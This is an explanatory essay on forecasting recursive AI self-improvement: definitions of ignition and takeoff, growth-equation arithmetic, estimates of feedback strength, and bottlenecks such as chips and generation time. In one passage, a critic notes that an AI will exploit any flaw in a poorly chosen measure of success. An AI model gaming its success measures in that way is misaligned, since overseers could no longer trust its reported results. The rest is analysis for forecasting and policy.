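# Forecasting AI self-improvement when both its start and its speed are uncertain

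## What the ignition point and the takeoff are

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, with or without human involvement. The ignition point is when AI's own contribution to AI research becomes large enough to keep speeding up AI progress. The takeoff is the period from ignition until AI systems are far more capable than any human expert, and a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less. Forecasters disagree about when ignition will come and how long the takeoff will last. They also disagree, less openly, about what would count as ignition, so people who expect exactly the same events can give dates several years apart.

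### From Good's argument to today's research loop

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

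Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this process has to repeat, a step that is usually left implicit. A first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each has to be better than the last at building AI. The process stops if the second AI is brilliant at everything except building AI.

Good's starting point was also more demanding than the argument needs. A machine that beats everyone at everything would be enough, but even a modest tool that makes AI researchers slightly faster helps improve AI further. Ord therefore uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly, applying it when humans still do almost all the work, when AI does all of it, and when the gains fade after a few rounds.

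By that standard the loop has been running for about a decade. Ord's examples begin in 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. In 2022 AI designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly, and by 2026 AI was writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes giving a commercial AI one prompt with no real detail. The AI trained a small language model from scratch, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, with some success. The model was still poor, as one would expect given how little computing power an ordinary user gets.

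The loop exists, but how strong it is remains an open question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, made up of the AI models, the people who work with them, the chips, the evaluation procedures and the organisations that turn a good idea into a successor model. The popular image of a lone AI rewriting its own code covers only a small part of this system.

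### Ignition, takeoff and human-level AI

Ignition is the date when the takeoff begins, and the takeoff then lasts for some length of time. Human-level AI could arrive on a different date from ignition.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a curve on which machine intelligence first reaches the human level, then the point where AI drives its own improvement, then the capability of human civilisation as a whole, and finally "strong superintelligence". He measured the takeoff from the human level and classified takeoffs by length. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to the chapter, lists his classes as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The terms have since changed meaning, so a nine-month takeoff, which is moderate in Bostrom's classification, counts as fast in most current discussion.

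Events need not follow Bostrom's order, either. An AI that is excellent at machine-learning research but very bad at running a hospital ward could start the loop without being human-level in any broad sense. And an AI that matches people at everything might not start it for a while, if it costs more than the researchers it could replace or if the laboratory has no spare chips for its experiments.

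People also define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI, in different ways. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly drops the term in favour of narrower milestones. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, uses "timelines" to mean the time until AI automates coding or AI research, and "takeoff" to mean the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project measures from an earlier point, automated coding, when he gives his odds of a takeoff in under a year. If automating the rest of AI research takes another two years and superintelligence follows a year later, the takeoff lasts one year by METR's definition and three by Lifland's.

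### How much faster is "faster"?

Some arithmetic is unavoidable here, since several tests for ignition depend on speed and people measure speed in at least two ways.

Effective compute, a common measure of AI progress, is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose a laboratory trains with three times as much computation as last year, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit. Its effective compute has grown ninefold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses these same figures to explain what doubling the rate of progress would mean. Effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold, because two years of ninefold growth would happen in one.

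Suppose the laboratory's computation keeps growing threefold a year, and AI's only effect is to make the researchers faster. Better algorithms then have to supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold growth a year. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the laboratory needs three years' worth of algorithmic progress every year.

Algorithmic progress depends on chips for testing ideas as well as on researchers' time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the simple assumption that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which makes the speed of algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling that speed therefore requires researchers to work nine times as fast. In this example, the labour uplift (how many times faster researchers work because of AI) is nine, while the progress acceleration (how many times faster AI capabilities improve)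 is only two. Cotra's own range for the labour uplift behind a doubling of progress is about four to nine, because she allows for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI.

The same calculation in reverse shows that productivity gains like those reported in surveys of programmers would produce smaller gains in overall progress. If every researcher worked twice as fast, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the two, because a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress is a far bigger change than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive. On the assumptions above, that acceleration would require researchers to be nearly six times as productive.

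A labour uplift of nine also differs from having nine times the staff, because large teams duplicate work and get in one another's way. Cotra pictures a tenfold uplift as a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Because researchers find the easy ideas first, the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain a faster pace.

### Bostrom's crossover

The oldest test in current use is Bostrom's "crossover", the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from the system's own actions rather than from others' work on it. Grace rephrases it as the point where most of a project's inputs are its own outputs.

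Her example is Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's employees also search the web, so the improvement helps them make the next one. But if they search for only a couple of minutes a day, about 0.5% of their working hours, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too weak for anyone to notice. For Google to reach crossover, its products would have to help employees with nearly everything they do, such as organising their thoughts, driving to work and cooking dinner, so that a 10% improvement in the products made the employees nearly 10% more productive.

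The example also shows that the crossover is hard to locate, because its timing depends on what counts as an input. An AI laboratory relies on chips, research and electricity from outside. If these all count, the laboratory's AI has to contribute more than much of the outside world before its improvement is "mainly" its own doing. The crossover comes far sooner if only the laboratory's own research counts. Grace did not think Bostrom's overall case for a quick passage from human level to superintelligence held up, and she found it weakest just before the crossover. A promising project would surely attract more effort, but projects do that all the time without coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of their own inputs.

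### Milestones of ability

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by the human work an AI could take over. An Automated Coder is an AI that can take over all the coding at a leading AI company. More precisely, if the company had to choose, it would rather keep the AI for coding than keep its human software engineers working without AI.

Besides coding, research requires deciding which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. Once AI has this as well, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues again base the test on a company's choice. AI passes if the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

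Two further milestones mark how far a takeoff has gone. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

In the AI Futures Model, an AI can reach either of two milestones that might count as ignition, the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher, without setting off runaway progress. The Automated Coder speeds up research, but a shortage of chips for experiments can severely limit the effect. The stage that the group calls the intelligence explosion begins at the Superhuman AI Researcher, and simulations of it range from a takeoff of months to a feedback loop that fizzles until the company gets more computing power.

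Both comparisons are with people who have no AI. A company could therefore reach the Superhuman AI Researcher while its human staff still added a good deal by working alongside the AI. No company is going to stop its staff from working for a year to test the AI alone, so someone will have to judge these milestones from indirect evidence.

### Anthropic's threshold

A company can instead track the speed of progress itself. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research that is met under either of two conditions. The first is that the company's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

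The acceleration condition has four parts. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to advance at double the rate it would otherwise expect. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to AI research. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic clarified the definition of doubling in April 2026, after readers found the wording unclear. The current text adds that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress, for the reason shown in the arithmetic above.

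METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks progress has crossed the acceleration threshold.

Measuring speed has a clear advantage over measuring ability, because speed shows up in results the company already collects. But it requires a baseline, and analysts can reasonably choose different ones because the field has never grown smoothly. They must also decide how much of the change AI caused. If the laboratory in the earlier example had bought enough chips to increase its computation 27-fold in a year, its effective compute would have grown 81-fold without any help from AI.

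### Burtsev's criticality test

Burtsev's test, published in September 2026, depends neither on a level of ability nor on the speed of progress. It compares two effects of the same small improvement in AI's capacity for research. The improvement makes further research more productive, and it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. If the gain is larger than the loss, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, much as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. Burtsev calls the ratio the recursive reproduction number:

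R = χa / σ

Here *a* is the recursive gain, the proportional rise in research productivity that one unit of added capability would bring if none of the gain were lost. The fraction χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of this gain that reaches a successor model after losses in evaluation, integration, training and deployment. The hardening rate σ is the proportional fall in the productivity of direct improvement for the same unit of capability. Capability is the logarithm of the fall in cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Self-amplifying improvement begins when R rises above 1.

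Suppose a small advance would make research 6% more productive, but half of that gain is lost because reviewers cannot keep up with the AI's output. That leaves 3%. The next advance has also become 2% harder to find, so R is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 and the loop amplifies the advance. If the next advance were 4% harder to find, R would be 0.75 and the effects of the first would die away.

In Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing R, so a laboratory can advance very fast while R is below 1. R can also pass 1 without anyone noticing, because just above the threshold the amplification is close to zero and looks like ordinary progress. Removing people from the loop does not in itself raise χ. A team with many humans can have a high χ if they check and merge the AI's work efficiently, while a fully autonomous system has a low χ if its results keep failing evaluation.

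R can also fall back below 1. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, it starts at 0.75, climbs to about 1.06, and drops below 1 again about three-fifths of the way to AGI. The brief period above 1 still leaves a lasting lead, and AGI arrives after 13 years instead of 24 with no feedback. In his two faster scenarios, R is above 1 from the start, although AGI is still more than eight years away in one and four and a half in the other. Ignition in these two scenarios comes well before human-level AI, which is the reverse of Bostrom's order.

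Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can each be below 1 while their combined system is above it, because each laboratory's improvements make the others more productive. Ignition might then happen at a particular time without happening in any single laboratory.

This is the clearest of the definitions, but it is hard to use for forecasting because, as Burtsev says, present data do not separately determine *a*, χ or σ. He chose the values in his scenarios to produce different kinds of behaviour, and the resulting years are not forecasts.

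### One history, five dates

The table gives an invented history of a single laboratory over nine years to show how far the tests can diverge. The speeds follow the arithmetic of the earlier example, with computation tripling each year and the rising difficulty of research left out. The last column gives the length of the takeoff for a forecaster who measures from that row to the arrival of superintelligence at the start of year 9.

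| Start of year | What happens at the laboratory | Test that it meets | Takeoff from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Researchers work 1.5 times as fast and progress runs 1.1 times as fast. Each gain now returns slightly more than rising difficulty takes away. | Burtsev's criticality | 7 years |
| 4 | AI can replace the coding staff. Labour uplift is 4 and progress acceleration 1.5. | Automated Coder | 5 years |
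| 5 | Labour uplift reaches 9 and progress acceleration 2, nearly all of it due to AI. | Anthropic's acceleration condition | 4 years |
| 7 | AI chooses, runs and interprets most of the experiments. | Bostrom's crossover, counting only work inside the laboratory | 2 years |
| 8 | The company would do better with AI alone than with the best researchers and no AI. | Superhuman AI Researcher | 1 year |

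Forecasters who agree on the facts can still place ignition in year 2 or year 8, depending on whether they define it as criticality or as the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher. The takeoff lasts most of a decade if measured from criticality, but is fast if measured from the Superhuman AI Researcher. With the finish fixed, each year by which a forecaster postpones ignition shortens the takeoff by a year. Someone who expects "late ignition and a fast takeoff" may therefore hold the same view of the future as someone who expects "early ignition and a slow one".

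The order of the rows can also change. If chips for experiments run short in year 4, the automated coders will spend much of their time waiting for results. The Automated Coder still arrives on schedule, but progress might not double until year 8 or later, after AI has learned to choose its experiments better. Someone who tracked only the speed of progress would then get no warning until the laboratory no longer needed its human researchers.

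### If ignition is gradual

One objection to defining an ignition point precisely is that AI takes over a little more of the work each month and the gains build up, so any line through the process is arbitrary. Burtsev's mathematics gives this objection some support, because amplification passes smoothly through zero at his threshold. So does Conitzer's account of a working group he joined in October 2026 at an event of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group was to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, but its members soon found that they had to be clearer about what the term meant. It could apply when humans are still needed for some steps but the whole process runs much faster, which Conitzer thought was already true, or when AI does everything and humans only supply hardware and approve the steps, perhaps without understanding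 them.

The objection is right that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but this hampers forecasting much less than it looks, because people can agree on when to respond to a gradual change without identifying exactly when it began. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the objection but still finds it useful to speak of a point where self-improvement has clearly begun in earnest, with people increasingly out of the loop, progress accelerating, and good reason to expect this to continue through what would once have been many years' worth of advances.

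To make a decision, people usually need a range of dates and a test that fits the decision. If the invented laboratory wants to protect its models against theft before they can do its coding, and the security work takes two years, it needs the range for the Automated Coder. If the earliest plausible date is the start of year 4, the work has to begin by the start of year 2, whether the true date is March or October of year 4. A government that worries about having too little time to react cares more about speed, so Anthropic's acceleration condition is closer to its concern. A plan for one date may be useless for another, and Mowshowitz lists others that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the first large effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

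A range loses its value when it mixes uncertainty about when AI will meet a test with uncertainty about which test counts as ignition. A forecaster who has settled on one test but is very unsure when AI will meet it could predict "ignition between year 2 and year 8", and more evidence about AI would help. Another forecaster could give the same range despite foreseeing the invented history in every detail, because they have not decided which row to call ignition. They only have to choose a definition.

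## Why the speed after ignition is hard to predict

Forecasters who agree on what counts as ignition can still disagree widely about what follows it. Two laboratories could reach ignition on the same day and improve at the same speed that week, yet one might then take three years to make the same further progress that takes the other more than twenty. In the growth model that much of the recent literature uses, a small difference in one number is enough to produce that gap.

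### The growth equation

Let A stand for the capability of an AI. Modellers often measure it as efficiency, meaning how much work the AI gets out of a given amount of computation, because nobody has an agreed scale for intelligence. The model is one line long:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

The constant k sets the speed at the start. The exponent r describes how strongly the AI's present level affects how fast it improves. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so A grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the one before when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1, although even then A never stops growing.

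Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 per year (the natural logarithm of 2), so that an AI with r = 1 doubles its capability every year.

| r | A after 6 months | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.91 | 3.4 | 21.5 years |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.43 | 2.11 | 5.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.46 | 2.34 | 10.6 | 2.8 years |

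All four paths start at the same speed, because 1 raised to any power is 1. After six months the fastest is only about 5% ahead of the slowest, and nobody measures AI progress that finely. For example, *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms that range from about threefold to about sixfold. By the end of the second year, the path with r = 1.5 has clearly pulled ahead, but by then it is less than ten months from the thousandfold gain.

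The starting speed matters as much as the exponent. If automating research made it ten times as fast overnight, k would be ten times as large and every time in the last column would shrink to a tenth. An AI with r = 0.8 would then gain its factor of 1,000 in just over two years, sooner than an AI with r = 1.5 and no such jump. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, treats the two effects separately. It first argues that laboratories could soon run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would speed up progress at once. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on r.

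So a low r does not rule out a fast takeoff. Ord makes the same point with the example of a constant tenfold speed-up, which would produce a decade of human-paced progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Where r comes from

Economists did not invent this equation for AI. It grew out of a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, who wanted to explain technological progress in general. In the notation that Ord uses, Jones's equation is:

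rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the useful work if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. The exponent β describes how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

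While people do the research, L grows slowly. Once AIs do it, L depends on A itself, because a more efficient AI can run more copies on the same chips. If C is the amount of computing hardware, the AI labour force is L = C × A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives:

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With the hardware held constant, δ × C^λ is a fixed number, the k of the simple equation, so r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

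Suppose λ is 0.6. When the AI's efficiency doubles, the laboratory has twice as many AI researchers, who do 1.52 times as much useful research. If β is 0.4, the next doubling needs 1.32 times as much research as the last, so progress speeds up by about 15% and r is 1.2. If β is 0.8, the next doubling needs 1.74 times as much, so progress slows by about 13% and r is 0.8. In the table above, an r of 1.2 gives five years and an r of 0.8 gives more than twenty.

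Nobody knows λ for a workforce of AIs. Estimates for human researchers may be too high for AIs, since a million copies of one model could easily have the same idea at the same time. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan worries that ideas become more alike when everyone does research with the same few models. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that loss and repetition will grow as laboratories put more agents and chips on a problem. Both are reasons to expect a lower λ, but neither includes a numerical estimate.

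The simple formula also leaves out gains in intelligence, which would make a takeoff faster. Ord notes that the formula describes AI labour becoming cheaper, but that a laboratory could also use this labour to make its AI smarter.

The other is more hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Suppose the hardware available to AI researchers also grew fourfold a year, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7. Then r is still 0.8, but k doubles every year, and the thousandfold gain takes about four years instead of 21.5. Most of that acceleration would come from money and factories, so it would end when they ran short.

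### Estimates of r

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent attempt to measure the feedback. It uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Its "total elasticity" of the rate of improvement with respect to A is the same as r, and progress can sustain its own acceleration when this elasticity is above 1.

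Part of this elasticity, the 1 − β in Jones's equation, exists even without AI researchers, and it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI has to make up the difference through a chain with two links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the discovery of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of these links, so one weak link is enough to keep the chain's contribution small. If 1% better algorithms made AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability made discovery 0.6% faster, the chain would contribute 0.3. Added to a 1 − β of 0.5, that makes r = 0.8.

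The paper's calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many AI tests on a single scale. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates that the gain per point has been roughly 9% since the launch of coding agents, and reports signs that it is rising.

AI's contribution is therefore about three-fifths of what it would need to be, which makes r roughly 1 − 0.4β, or 0.8 if β is 0.5 and 0.6 if β is 1. However, in a short note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration behind these figures very loose and describe it as a first draft.

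The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more sceptical. He thinks the loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong as it is today to sustain itself, let alone run away, because progress keeps getting harder. Keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and he thinks laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

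Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to illustrate the strength of the loop. If he means the same quantity as they do, AI now supplies only a tenth to a fifth of the necessary feedback. With β = 0.5, r would be 0.55 to 0.6, and the thousandfold gain in the first table would take 54 to 69 years on fixed hardware.

| Estimate | Feedback as a share of what is needed | r if β = 0.5 | r if β = 1 |
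|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | about 60% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Naam | 10–20% | 0.55–0.6 | 0.1–0.2 |

So two recent analyses that draw on the same model differ by a factor of three to six in their estimates of the loop's strength today, though they agree that r is currently below 1. These estimates describe AI that still leaves much of the research to people, but a forecast of takeoff needs the value of r after ignition. Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

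Estimates of r from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some papers use r for the ratio λ/β. This ratio has the same threshold of 1 as Ord's r but otherwise takes different values. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5.

### The time one round takes

Whenever r is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time under the simple equation. In the example, this takes 7.2 years for r = 1.2 and 2.9 years for r = 1.5. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The usual view is that the equation might fit well for a while and then stop fitting. In his August 2026 paper, he examines what would have to be true for A to reach infinity at all, and the answer changes how one should picture a takeoff.

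Growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date. Ord's example is a rate of improvement equal to A × log A, which could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially. Ord admits that this is a narrow case, and that a little duplication or rising difficulty would be enough to prevent it.

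A laboratory improves AI in rounds. It trains a model, uses it to develop the next one, and then has to train that. Take r = 2 and k = 1, for which the smooth equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the AI instead improves in separate rounds and adds A² each time, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but A is still finite after every round. For A to reach infinity by a given date, the laboratory would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds would have to shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite.

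Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He illustrates its importance with a 1985 thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite.

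If no round can be shorter than three months, the first four doublings take 3.75 years, as before. After that, the AI's speed doubles every three months, so growth is still extremely fast but is now an ordinary exponential. The AI passes a thousandfold gain after 5.25 years instead of just under four, and a millionfold gain after 7.75 years.

Ord thinks such a floor on the length of each round is very likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but that changes so little of the system that the gains would soon run out. He therefore finds it plausible that growth in a takeoff would begin at the human pace, accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential, and then flatten out as the AI approached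 some limit.

Burtsev derives a similar limit from his own equations. More chips and staff can speed up an amplifying loop, but the length of the development cycle limits how fast it can go. If his reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle lasts six months, an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however much the laboratory spends.

Forecasters therefore need to know how long a round takes and how much shorter it could get, and they can't learn either from growth rates alone. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times. He also warns against reading too much into a run of rising growth rates. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would still be finite on every future date even if the pattern continued forever. Measuring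 r above 1 for a while also doesn't prove that an explosion is under way, because r can change at capability levels that no AI has reached yet.

### Too few chips for experiments

The best-known argument for a slow takeoff is that AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. A laboratory can use its chips more efficiently, but only up to a point, and it cannot get new ones as quickly as it can copy AI researchers. A million AI researchers would therefore spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

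How much the queue slows research depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. The next table uses their standard formula to show how many times faster research would go, with labour and chips weighted equally and the number of chips fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 4 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
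|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 32 | no limit |

The bottom row is the square-root rule that Cotra assumes. In the top row, even unlimited labour only doubles the speed of research. Yet someone who watched a laboratory's labour quadruple could hardly tell the rows apart, and present experience is much closer to a fourfold increase than to a thousandfold one.

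Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* challenges the premise that a laboratory can make do with fewer chips only up to a point. It argues that labour can probably replace computation in AI research more easily than economists have found one input can replace another in other industries. On this view, there is a good chance that a chip shortage would not slow a software-driven intelligence explosion until its late stages.

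That seems a fair reply to simply borrowing an elasticity from manufacturing, but it does not establish the right elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs the feedback could run short of, including human labour, data, and computation for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. According to the METR note, the evidence is not overwhelming for any of these shortages, and a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

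### Tests that intelligence cannot hurry

Some experiments take a long time no matter how many chips a laboratory has, because a new material has to be made or a drug has to act on a living body. Hendrik Luuk (2026) uses this fact to argue against fast takeoff in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He starts from the premise that a fast takeoff requires both a large advantage from intelligence and a short total time.

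In his model, a researcher has a pool of ideas, some good and some useless, and tests them one at a time. Intelligence is the probability of going straight to the best idea instead of picking one at random. Suppose one researcher always goes straight to the best idea and another does so a tenth of the time. If half the ideas are good, the first researcher finds a good one only 1.8 times as fast, because random picks often succeed. If one idea in a hundred is good, the first is about nine times as fast. The advantage can never exceed a factor of ten, the ratio between their levels of intelligence.

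A problem hard enough to give intelligence a large advantage may also take a long time to solve, as Luuk's simulations illustrate. On an easy problem, a superintelligent agent finished in about 12 steps and was 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one. When three-quarters of the ideas were useless, it was 7.5 times as fast but still needed 13 steps. The gap widened because the ordinary agent slowed down. When Luuk made each test a hundred times as long, to represent physical experiments, even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital case.

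Luuk's argument depends mostly on its last premise, that the necessary tests are slow. He accepts that this premise can fail when the tests run on computers, which is a large exception because most experiments in AI research do. His argument is stronger against stories in which a new superintelligence invents advanced nanotechnology within days than against rapid improvement in software. It still has some force against the software case, since a training run that lasts for months is also a slow test.

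The tenfold ceiling deserves less weight because it follows from defining intelligence as a probability. Under that definition, a researcher who already succeeds a tenth of the time can improve at most tenfold. A real researcher might also think of an idea that was never in the pool, or design one experiment that replaces fifty.

### Judgement, data and narrow progress

The parts of research that people find hard to put into words may also limit its speed. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that someone can specify as a task, leaving humans with the essential but hard-to-formalise work between the tasks. Research would then go no faster than humans could do that work.

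In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks AI research is unusually easy to formalise. He compares it with mathematics, where AI went from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, in 88 hours in 2026. AI did this without showing much sign that it could ask deep new questions. Mathematicians care about such questions because they want to understand, but an AI laboratory mostly wants to know whether a method produces a better model. Patel therefore expects persistent search through known ideas to work even better in AI research. He now expects superintelligence by 2030.

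Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that the hard part is choosing the measure of success, because an AI will exploit any flaw in a bad one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures already exist. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it was not trained on, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves.

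AI research, like mathematics, has something to check results against, but the checking may take longer. A computer can often verify a formal proof soon after an AI has written it, whereas a laboratory may have to train a large model to find out whether a promising training method still works at full size. The comparison with mathematics is therefore a good reason to expect many more ideas, but a weaker reason to expect shorter rounds of improvement.

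Patel has a more concrete answer to the worry that AI will run out of good data. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Machine-learning researchers do both jobs, so an AI that could replace them could also keep improving the data. It is less clear how far this extends to skills that people rarely write down.

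That doubt raises the possibility, which Cunningham and colleagues take seriously, that AI becomes rapidly better at AI research while its other abilities lag behind. Ord argues that this might happen because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such answers exist. Patel counters that advances in learning methods tend to spread to other fields. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to work for generating images as well. The history so far supports him. But a forecaster who uses a single A in the growth equation assumes that he is right, because the equation then can't represent an AI that improves in one field and stands still in another.

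### The case for a twenty-year gap

The essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) combines several of these limits into a timeline. In it, AI takes over the whole process of building its successors between 2028 and 2032, but takeoff may not come until the 2040s.

Today's models think perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, but they learn a deep new skill only when someone trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. Most of that time is spent waiting for chips to finish their work, so replacing the human staff with AI does not shorten it much.

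More chips would help, but the essay expects growth in computing power to slow sharply from about 2032, as the industry runs short of chipmaking machines and skilled workers. Robots would have to relieve these shortages. AI would make robots generally useful by 2030–2034, and three to five years later robot-run factories could support as much computing hardware as human industry. If those factories doubled their capacity every year, they would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. By 2044–2050, training a new model would take a thousandth of the time, and inventions that might otherwise have needed centuries of research would arrive within months.

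Critics in the comments below the essay dispute its premise about chips, pointing out that chipmakers have faster designs planned and that investors who see the shortage coming will pay for new factories before it arrives. The author replies that transistors no longer shrink much, so the world's total output depends mainly on the number of lithography machines that print the finest circuits. This reply is reasonably strong, since nobody can build such machines quickly.

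The premise most likely to fail is that nobody will find a better way for AI to learn in the meantime. A method that let a model pick up skills while it worked, as people do, would remove the wait between generations, and the author thinks existing chips would be enough to use it. The author therefore presents the essay's dates as an upper bound, and gives a 50% chance that takeoff will happen by 2032.

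## Expressing uncertainty about the date of ignition

A 50% chance of takeoff by 2032 leaves out most of what a planner would want to know. A forecaster who is nearly sure that takeoff will come between 2030 and 2034 could give that figure, and so could one who thinks it might come next year or not for sixty years. To show the difference, each has to give a probability distribution, which spreads 100% over all the possible dates and "never". A forecast of ignition also needs a stated test for ignition, since the tests in the invented history above gave dates up to six years apart.

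### What one date hides

Forecasters usually summarize such a distribution by its median, the date by which they give ignition a 50% chance of having happened. The median is often later than the mode, the single most likely year, because ignition can't come earlier than now but can come arbitrarily late, which gives the distribution a long tail of distant years.

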